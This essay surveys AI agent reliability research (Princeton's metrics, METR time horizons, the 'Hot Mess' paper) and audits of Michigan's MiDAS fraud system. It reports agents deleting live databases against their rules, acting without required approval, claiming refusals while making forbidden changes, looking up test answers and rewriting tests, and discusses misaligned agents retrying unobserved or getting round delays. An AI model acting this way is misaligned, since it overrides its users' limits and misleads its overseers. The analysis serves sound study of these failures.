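| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when the task is the same? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
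| Safety | Does it keep to the rules, and how bad are its violations? | Compliance, harm severity |

*Outcome consistency* starts from *p*, here the share of runs in which the agent completed a given task:

Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

The formula (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is an agent's chance of success, gives 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time both score 0.64.

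The researchers wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on accuracy, which they report separately, so an agent that nearly always fails can still score high. An owner can plan around a task that the agent always fails, but a high score is good news only when accuracy is also high. Consistency isn't always desirable, since someone who asks for party ideas doesn't want the same ones each time.

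The other consistency metrics compare how the agent worked on each run. Suppose it reads a file, edits it and runs a test, and on the next run edits first, then reads, then tests. One metric compares the mix of actions, which is identical in both runs, so the score is 1. Another compares their order by counting the steps that must change to turn one sequence into the other. Here that is two out of three, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. For resources such as time and money, the score falls as their use varies more between runs. If the standard deviation of every resource is half its average, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

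Each robustness metric is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.90.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. *Discrimination* is the AUC used for the sepsis alarm, here the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. The *Brier score* combines this with calibration:

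Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check, and it scores 0.79. An equally accurate agent that states 95% confidence when it succeeds and 30% when it fails scores 0.97.

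Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

### Why safety is not in the average

The fourth dimension has its own formula:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that deleted the customer database in 1% of its tasks but otherwise kept every rule would have a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall reliability from 0.80 to 0.85.

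Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and want people to treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. The formula still has the problem it was meant to avoid, because a score of 0.99 looks excellent whether the violations are a hundred small overcharges or a few deleted databases. Someone choosing an agent would learn more from the number of high-severity violations.

### Testing fifteen models

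Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that people answer correctly more than 90% of the time, but that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. The second came from the airline part of τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved the models' measured calibration in particular, since an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

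Each model did every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results can still vary because of tiny rounding differences and changing loads on the servers.

They then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations such as "latest census pls".
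- The data arrived in a different format, for example with "14:00:00" changed to "2:00 PM".
- The tools failed on purpose, which is *fault injection*. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, most often a timeout or a server error.

The fault test was milder than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. An agent making ten calls would have about a one in five chance of seeing an error. The near-perfect scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with broken tools.

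### Accuracy rose more than reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores for all fifteen agents:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 |
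| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The first two rows aren't directly comparable, because even the worst agent scored 0.69 on reliability and so had less room to improve. The results for each dimension are more informative.

Consistency improved very little. The most accurate agent scored 0.77 for consistency, and one that completed only 28% of its tasks scored 0.76. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order.

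Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, though all the agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. On GAIA, newer models therefore got better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Most models' confidence ratings on GAIA were still somewhat useful for deciding which results to trust, while on τ-bench only the ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were useful for this.

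Most models handled changed data formats well, but some did much worse on GAIA when the request was reworded. The researchers suggest that an airline request leads to a few possible actions however someone phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of a web question can send the agent on a completely different search.

The newest models broke far fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, ahead of skipping identity checks or making changes the customer hadn't approved. Most violations were low or moderate in severity.

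The first version of the study covered models released up to January 2026. The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. People disagree about whether further progress will fix this.

### Weaknesses of the study

The final version also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The original divided the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate, but calculated the two in slightly different ways. With five runs, the ratio was always 1.25 unless all the runs agreed. This made the score negative, and the program raised it to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded three times. Four readers independently noticed the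 mistake.

The corrected formula still gives slightly high scores when there are few runs. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and chance often makes the split more uneven, so the agent would score 0.2 on average. More runs would reduce this error.

The researchers also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers. Some went straight to websites that had copied the test, and the answers were also in a file the agents could open. The researchers blocked access to both before producing the final results.

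The results are also limited because the two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do. The researchers used a single *scaffold* for each set, the program that gives a model its tools and passes it instructions, and a different scaffold could make the same model more or less reliable. They did not test Cursor or Replit's agent. A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken rules and how badly, and it can make mistakes.

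The τ-bench results also include too few runs to rule out rare disasters. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130. By the rule used for driverless cars, an agent with no severe violations in 130 independent runs could still have a violation rate of about 2.3%. Repeating a task is less informative than running a new one, so the real uncertainty is larger.

This makes one of the researchers' claims look too strong. They say their metrics could have revealed the weakness in Replit's agent before its release, by measuring the severity of its errors and checking whether it still obeyed a reworded ban on deleting the database. The test is sensible, but they didn't run it on Replit's agent, and neither set of tasks includes a code freeze.

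### Looking for rare damage

A more direct way to find destructive behaviour is to repeat risky tasks many times and check what the agent did to the data. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) did this with nine models and 20 office tasks in a simulated company. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and looked for irreversible changes outside the task. Merely failing the task didn't count as damage.

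In one task, the agent had to process a change to the company's systems that needed a board's approval, so the right thing to do was to stop and wait. Models from all six families that Khurdi tested went ahead without approval, in from 1 of 16 runs to 12 of 16. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, did so in 5 of 32 runs.

None of the models did damage in every run of any task. A tester who tried the approval task once with Opus 4.6 would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With five runs, as in the Princeton study, the chance of missing the problem would still be 43% (27/32 to the fifth power). The tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it.

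Checking the database also showed that models from one family sometimes made the forbidden change but wrote that they had refused. A judge who relied on that statement in the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

These figures don't show how often agents cause damage at work. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage possible, and the approval task was the only one of the 20 in which Opus 4.6 caused any. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes their behaviour more variable than in the Princeton tests. But companies normally run agents with some randomness, so one run without damage probably proves little about their agents too.

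### How reliable an agent has to be

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more an agent does on its own, the more reliable it has to be. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can still be useful if a programmer reviews every suggestion, but it is unacceptable if nobody reviews its work. They suggest an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before moving from an isolated trial to real work.

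Such minimums would often have to be very high. An agent that handles 200 refunds a day and gets 99% of them right averages two mistakes a day, and has only a 13% chance of making none on a given day (0.99 to the 200th power). For a 95% chance of making none, it would have to get about 99.97% right. An owner who can tolerate a few small errors can set a lower minimum, unless a single error might delete everything in the database.

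The two deletions show that supervision needs to be assessed for each kind of action an agent can take, not only for the product as a whole. Both agents were coding assistants working for someone who could read what they wrote, but the deletions took effect before anyone could review them. An agent that can safely draft code on its own may still need approval to delete a volume.

Written rules can't provide that approval step, since both agents had rules and broke them. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. Permissions and checks should be outside the agent's control. Crane similarly wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Pan and colleagues add that evidence of reliability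 expires when the model, its instructions or its tools change, so an agent that has earned wider access may have to earn it again after an update.

Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to reverse the mistake rather than preventing it. This works for a deleted database but not for an email that has already reached a customer, so an agent that sends emails unsupervised has to meet a higher standard than one that can only move files to a recycling bin.

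## Whether harmful mistakes fade as models improve

AI agents became much more accurate over two years but only slightly more consistent, so better models may keep making harmful mistakes. But safety researchers at Google DeepMind expect ordinary engineering to deal with mistakes and concentrate on misuse and misalignment instead.

### The case for ordinary engineering

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work. It defines a mistake as a harmful output from a system that didn't know the output would cause harm its developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know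 the line needs maintenance.

They give three reasons for leaving mistakes out of their plan:

- Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, and companies are already working hard to make AI more capable.
- Nobody is trying to cause mistakes, so the testing and safety engineering that limit human error should limit AI error too. Where people do face attackers, defences strong enough to stop an attack should also stop an accident.
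- A mistake is unlikely to cause severe harm by itself. "Severe" here means bad enough to significantly harm humanity, and a few well-meant actions can rarely do that.

They allow two exceptions. First, an AI system doing scientific research could develop a dangerous technology without realising it. Their example is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which scientists have already warned about. Second, competition could push countries to deploy AI in the military even though the stakes are extreme.

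For cases that need more assurance, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of extreme-stakes decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons. They also recommend releasing systems in stages, as driverless car companies do, and using *shields*, which check that each action is safe before it takes effect. An AI system that cools data centres already uses a shield.

### How well the reasons hold up

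The first reason is partly right. Epic's revised sepsis model is much better than the original, and newer language models make fewer severe medical errors than the worst older ones. But even a more capable model can make a poor decision when it lacks information. Shah and colleagues mention that medical staff often pass on important facts by word of mouth, and an AI system that sees only the digital records can miss these.

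A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If a model's rate of serious errors halves in a year while people use it four times as much, the number of serious errors doubles.

The second reason is the weakest. Police officers, doctors and Uber's safety operator were supposed to catch the software's errors, but often didn't. Defences against attackers didn't help PocketOS either, because the agent that deleted its database used a valid token. Software mistakes can also be less isolated than human ones, since every copy of a program may have the same fault. Michigan's MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as benefit fraud, which is a great deal of harm even though no single case would count as severe by DeepMind's standard.

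The third reason is the strongest. None of the accidents described so far came close to harming humanity as a whole, so a plan about such harm can reasonably give mistakes low priority. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other risks are important. Their argument is about what their own field should work on, and doesn't show that a hospital can ignore a bad alarm.

The exception for dangerous research will probably matter more as models improve. A strong system, unlike a weak one, might invent a harmful technology by accident, and a shield can't block a danger that nobody has recognised. AI already contributes to research in at least one field, AI itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of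 AI progress at Anthropic.

### Does it work at all?

In 2022 Raji and colleagues argued that people should first ask whether an AI system works, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They complained that critics of AI, as well as its promoters, tended to assume that the products worked. For example, auditors of hiring software mostly checked whether it selected people from protected groups at a high enough rate, and rarely whether it could identify good workers.

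They also called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature". They wrote that anyone who worries that AI will work too well has to assume "that it works at all". In their view, such fears assume that companies can already get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective, and that the only difficulty is choosing the right one.

Progress in 2025 and 2026 has made this second claim out of date. In March 2025 the best public models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they could do the same for tasks that take up to 27 hours. Companies can now get AI to carry out a wide range of clearly stated objectives, so it is no longer premature to worry about what happens when the objective is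 wrong. The claim was fairly accurate for most products in 2022, but safety research takes years, and people who began it then had less than five years before models became this capable.

The argument for asking first whether a product works still holds. Ontario's buyers gave an AI scribe's accuracy 4% of the marks, and hundreds of hospitals turned on a sepsis alarm before anyone independent had validated it. But the argument is about which questions to ask first when evaluating a single product. It doesn't show that research on incompetence should come before research on misalignment, because the same model can be excellent at writing software and unreliable at summarising a consultation.

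### What a stricter success rate costs

The 27-hour figure is a *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. To calculate it, METR times experts on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the experts' times. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

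Users wouldn't want a refund agent that fails half the time, so the 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 80% success, is closer to what most of them need. According to *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, while its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, about 5.5 times as long.

METR's curve is logistic, which means that the odds of success change by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles. Two points are enough to draw the whole curve. With *r* as the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, the horizon at any success rate *p* is:

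Horizon at *p* = 50% horizon / *r*^(ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / ln 4)

The 4 is there because a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The last column below assumes that the ratio is still 5.5 for the best models of November 2026, so only the first figure in that column is a measurement.

| Required success rate | GPT-5, August 2025 | Best public models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
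| 80% | 25 minutes | about 5 hours |
| 95% | about 4 minutes | about 45 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 6 minutes |

The estimates for 95% and 99% are rough because they depend on a few failures at short tasks. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, suggests that this model would have had a far longer 80% horizon if it hadn't failed some tasks that take people less than a minute. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. In that range, a small improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon a lot.

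The 50% horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

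Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they become ten times longer in a year. On the assumptions behind the table, today's best models fail about 6% of one-hour tasks, and the best models a year from now would fail about 1%. Mistakes on any fixed task would quickly become rarer. But people tend to give better models longer jobs. If the jobs also become ten times longer, the models will fail as often as before, and each failure may waste or damage more.

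Horizons on real work are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal tasks. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on other tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but OpenAI's own figures also show a large gap. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

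### Checkable and open-ended work

Part of this gap comes from the kind of task. Companies train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of work.

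METR's latest tests give this view some support. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR's staff are specialists who would reject many people's test designs too. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may be widening because models are improving faster at easy-to-score ones.

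If the gap keeps growing, the remaining mistakes will be harder to catch. Automated tests can catch faulty code before anyone uses it, but there is no such check for a plausible but bad recommendation, or for a medical note that leaves out a symptom. Training would then remove the easily detected errors first, lowering the overall error rate but raising the share of the remaining errors that nobody notices.

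### The same error every time, or a different one

Besides asking how often advanced models will fail, researchers have asked how they will fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it measures errors that the model makes consistently. *Variance* measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error.

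Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg, and four invented systems each recommend a dose many times:

| System | Doses it recommends | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 14 mg | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 6 mg or 14 mg, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| C | 10 mg or 14 mg, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| D | 10 mg in 99 runs out of 100, otherwise 14 mg | 0.0016 | 0.1584 | 0.16 | 99% |

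A and B have the same total error but need different remedies. A doctor who asks B the same question twice will get different answers half the time, which is a warning. A gives the same wrong dose every time, so repeating the question doesn't reveal the error.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how a model would react to being shut down. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

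Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on every kind of task. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer and produce more scattered answers, the researchers split the runs for each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer runs were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

Larger models gave mixed results. On general-knowledge questions, larger versions of Qwen3 were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly more incoherent on the hardest. In the mathematical task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

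Averaging *E* answers helped by cutting the variance to about 1/*E* of its original size, and the bias stayed the same. But this remedy doesn't suit irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, because an agent can't repeat them and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) raises several objections in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One is that incoherence is a share of the error, so it doesn't measure the error's size. System D, for example, is nearly twice as incoherent as C but has one-fiftieth of the error. If a system can give only one wrong answer to a question, its incoherence on that question equals its success rate, so any system that rarely fails will look incoherent.

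RobertM also objects that incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew in most of the experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher on the study, replied in the same discussion that larger or more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent in two of three settings. But one of those settings is the artificial mathematical task, and the other is a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, organisations and AI models. For real language models, the evidence on how size affects incoherence is mixed, as RobertM says. The researchers admitted that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

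*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. The extra scatter in the answers would then come from the questions and not the models. This doubt about the cause is reasonable, but someone who gives a model a long task has to deal with unpredictable errors either way.

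The researchers acknowledge a more serious limitation. They chose tasks with a clear right answer and, in their view, no meaningful error in the goals the models had learned from. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. The study therefore shows that the models of 2025 often failed in scattered ways when their goals were roughly right, but not that capable models will seldom pursue wrong goals.

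### When a lack of skill is really a wrong goal

An AI system can also look incompetent because it has learned the wrong goal. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might have bad aim, or it might have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded. Improving its aim would reduce the harm in the first case but increase it in the second.

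The essay applies this to chatbots that make things up. Suppose a model's training gives it one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, and "I don't know" becomes the best reply. The new scoring changes the model's behavior without adding to its knowledge.

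This probably explains only some invented answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents' confidence ratings were no better at identifying their wrong answers to web research questions, so some of these models may be unable to detect when they are guessing. The essay also lists flattery, and coding agents that rewrite tests so their code passes. Rewriting tests is a more convincing example of a wrong goal, because an agent that can rewrite a test can usually leave it alone.

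A reader of the essay objected that its view counts any deviation from what people want as misalignment, including ordinary bugs. Shah and colleagues face the same difficulty. They classify harm as misalignment if its cause lies inside the system or its training, including faulty training data, and as a mistake if its cause lies in circumstances the system knew nothing about. One of their examples of misalignment is loan software biased against minority groups.

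By that standard, the original Epic Sepsis Model was arguably misaligned, because it had learned from its training data to rely on doctors' own orders. Many of the failures that Raji and colleagues collected would also count as misaligned. DeepMind's argument is therefore narrower than it first appears, because it leaves to ordinary engineering only the harm from missing information, which is only part of what people usually call incompetence.

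Testers can often tell a lack of information from a wrong goal by changing one thing and rerunning the task. Suppose someone recreates the PocketOS task and tells the agent that the storage volume holds live data. If the agent now leaves the volume alone, it had lacked information. If it deletes the volume every time, it probably has a wrong goal, such as finishing the task no matter what harm it does. If it deletes the volume only in some runs, the cause is less clear. Khurdi got this kind of result when models sometimes made a change without the required approval. A fixed wrong goal would presumably have had the same effect in every run, so those models seem more unreliable than misaligned, but their owners would still have to keep them away from live data.

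### Incompetence as protection

More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they may also be able to do harm that weaker models can't. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

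Unreliability can protect people from a misaligned agent. Suppose the agent has a harmful plan with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If it completes each step 90% of the time, the whole plan works 12% of the time (0.9 to the 20th power). At 99% per step, the plan works 82% of the time. The same improvement would also make a useful 20-step task, such as moving a company's records to a new system, succeed far more often.

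This protection works only if someone notices the failed attempts. An agent that has a 12% chance of success per attempt and can try 20 times unobserved has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The protection also weakens as models improve, and METR's figures suggest they are improving quickly.

Controls outside the model don't have this drawback. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues recommend treating the AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. Limited access would also have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which may have been an honest mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay helps against both mistakes and wrong goals, though a more capable agent with a wrong goal might look for a way around it.

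## What audits of algorithmic systems are made to check

Delays and limited access can contain the damage from a faulty system, but someone still has to find the fault. One way is an *audit*, in which outsiders examine a system, or the organisation using it, against stated criteria. Auditors mostly find the problems their criteria cover, so they can check data security, paperwork or discrimination without testing whether the system does its job.

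### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

Michigan had financial reasons to automate its search for benefit fraud. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, explains that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In response, the agency launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013.

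MiDAS did not learn from data. It followed logic trees, which are branching sets of rules that people had written, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal case about the system. A fraud finding took four steps:

1. MiDAS compared a person's claim with other records, such as the wages that employers had reported, and flagged mismatches.
2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. Midpage (2019), which summarises an earlier ruling in the same case, reports that the questionnaire didn't explain why the person was under suspicion.
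3. If the person didn't reply, or picked certain answers, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud.
4. The agency stopped any benefits and demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. It could take the debt from wages and tax refunds.

The wage comparison could flag honest people. Employers report wages by the quarter, but people claim benefits by the week. MiDAS used what Midpage calls income-spreading rules. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. If a program spreads her $6,000 evenly over 13 weeks, she seems to have earned about $462 in each week she claimed benefits.

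MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes documents, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data as the cause.

Grant Bauserman's case, described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), shows how hard it was to correct a mistake. He had stopped collecting benefits in March 2014. That December the agency told him he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It did not review the information he had sent until that September, when it agreed that he had been eligible all along. It later returned his money.

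### How many findings were wrong

In December 2016 the agency said it had reviewed 22,427 fraud cases and overturned 93% of them, or about 20,900, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that MiDAS had decided these cases without human help, and that Congressman Sander Levin had requested the review.

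The usually quoted 93% figure covers only part of the cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives a fuller count, covering 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people had not appealed. The reversal counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed | Share reversed |
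|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

If the 22,427 cases in the first count are among the 40,195, then the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

MiDAS working alone had a positive predictive value of about 15%. Its sensitivity is unknown because nobody reviewed the claims it let through.

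Findings were more reliable when an investigator was involved. This may be partly because investigators received cases with stronger evidence, since the agency didn't assign cases at random. Almost half of their findings were still wrong, which makes investigators another weak check on software.

The agency says that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. If that is right, MiDAS was better at detecting overpayments than the 85% suggests. But fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of it. The tool had a validity problem because it measured mismatches and missing replies, and the agency treated the result as proof of dishonesty.

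### What the state auditor looked at

Michigan's unemployment agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The Michigan Auditor General published *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) six months later. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), the auditor examined how well the agency secured the system, who had access to it, and how it passed appeals to judges.

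The report also contained some evidence about accuracy. When people appealed against fraud findings, judges affirmed the agency's decision 8% of the time, compared with 21% for its other decisions. That rate is low enough that the fraud detector needs checking, but not everyone in the remaining 92% was cleared, since judges dismissed some cases and sent others back to the agency. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than those who don't.

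The agency responded mostly about security, saying that it had trained its staff and that nobody had breached the MiDAS servers. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it had accused them (FOX 17, 2016). Clearer explanations would help people defend themselves, but they would not stop the agency from making false accusations.

A small test could have found the main fault in MiDAS. Suppose an auditor had picked ten of its findings at random and asked experienced investigators to decide each case afresh. Because 85% of all findings were wrong, at least five of the ten would have been wrong in 99.9% of such samples. Showing that failures are rare takes far more testing. A driverless car, for example, needs to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that its fatal failures are rare.

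The state also had little financial reason to look. The Wisconsin Law Review notes that MiDAS drastically increased Michigan's own funds.

### How the litigation ended

The courts never had to decide how accurate MiDAS was. Bauserman and others sued in 2015, arguing that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants had to file within six months of first losing property, which Bauserman had done but another plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not. In July 2022 the court held, four to three, that people could sue the state for money when it violated their rights in this way.

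The Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Carr puts the number of claimants at about 3,000, which works out to less than $7,000 each on average, before deducting any legal fees. The state had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, and the filing deadline probably explains much of why so few of them were claimants.

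The state had separately begun refunding more than $20.8 million after its own reviews. The refunds return only the money the state took, but Carr describes claimants who had lost homes and vehicles, and some who still fail credit checks.

The agency's supervisors won the federal case in 2023, when the judges found that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Another federal suit ended in an agreement in 2017, when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said it would continue to delay collection while someone appealed a fraud finding. Bauserman would have kept his tax refund under such a rule.

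### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and runs its programmes, uses broader criteria than Michigan's auditor did. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied a framework that it had published the year before. The framework covers five areas:

- *Governance*: whether the algorithm has a clear purpose and someone is responsible for it.
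- *Model and data*: whether the organisation understands the model and checks the quality of its data and results.
- *Privacy*: whether the organisation handles personal data lawfully and tells people about it.
- *IT controls*: who can get into the system or change it.
- *Ethics*: whether the algorithm treats people fairly, which overlaps with the other areas.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crimes are likely. The national office for identity data used an algorithm to assess whether passport photographs were good enough, but could not check for itself whether the assessments were correct. That office and the government's migration directorate had both outsourced their algorithms, but had not agreed with their suppliers on who was responsible for what.

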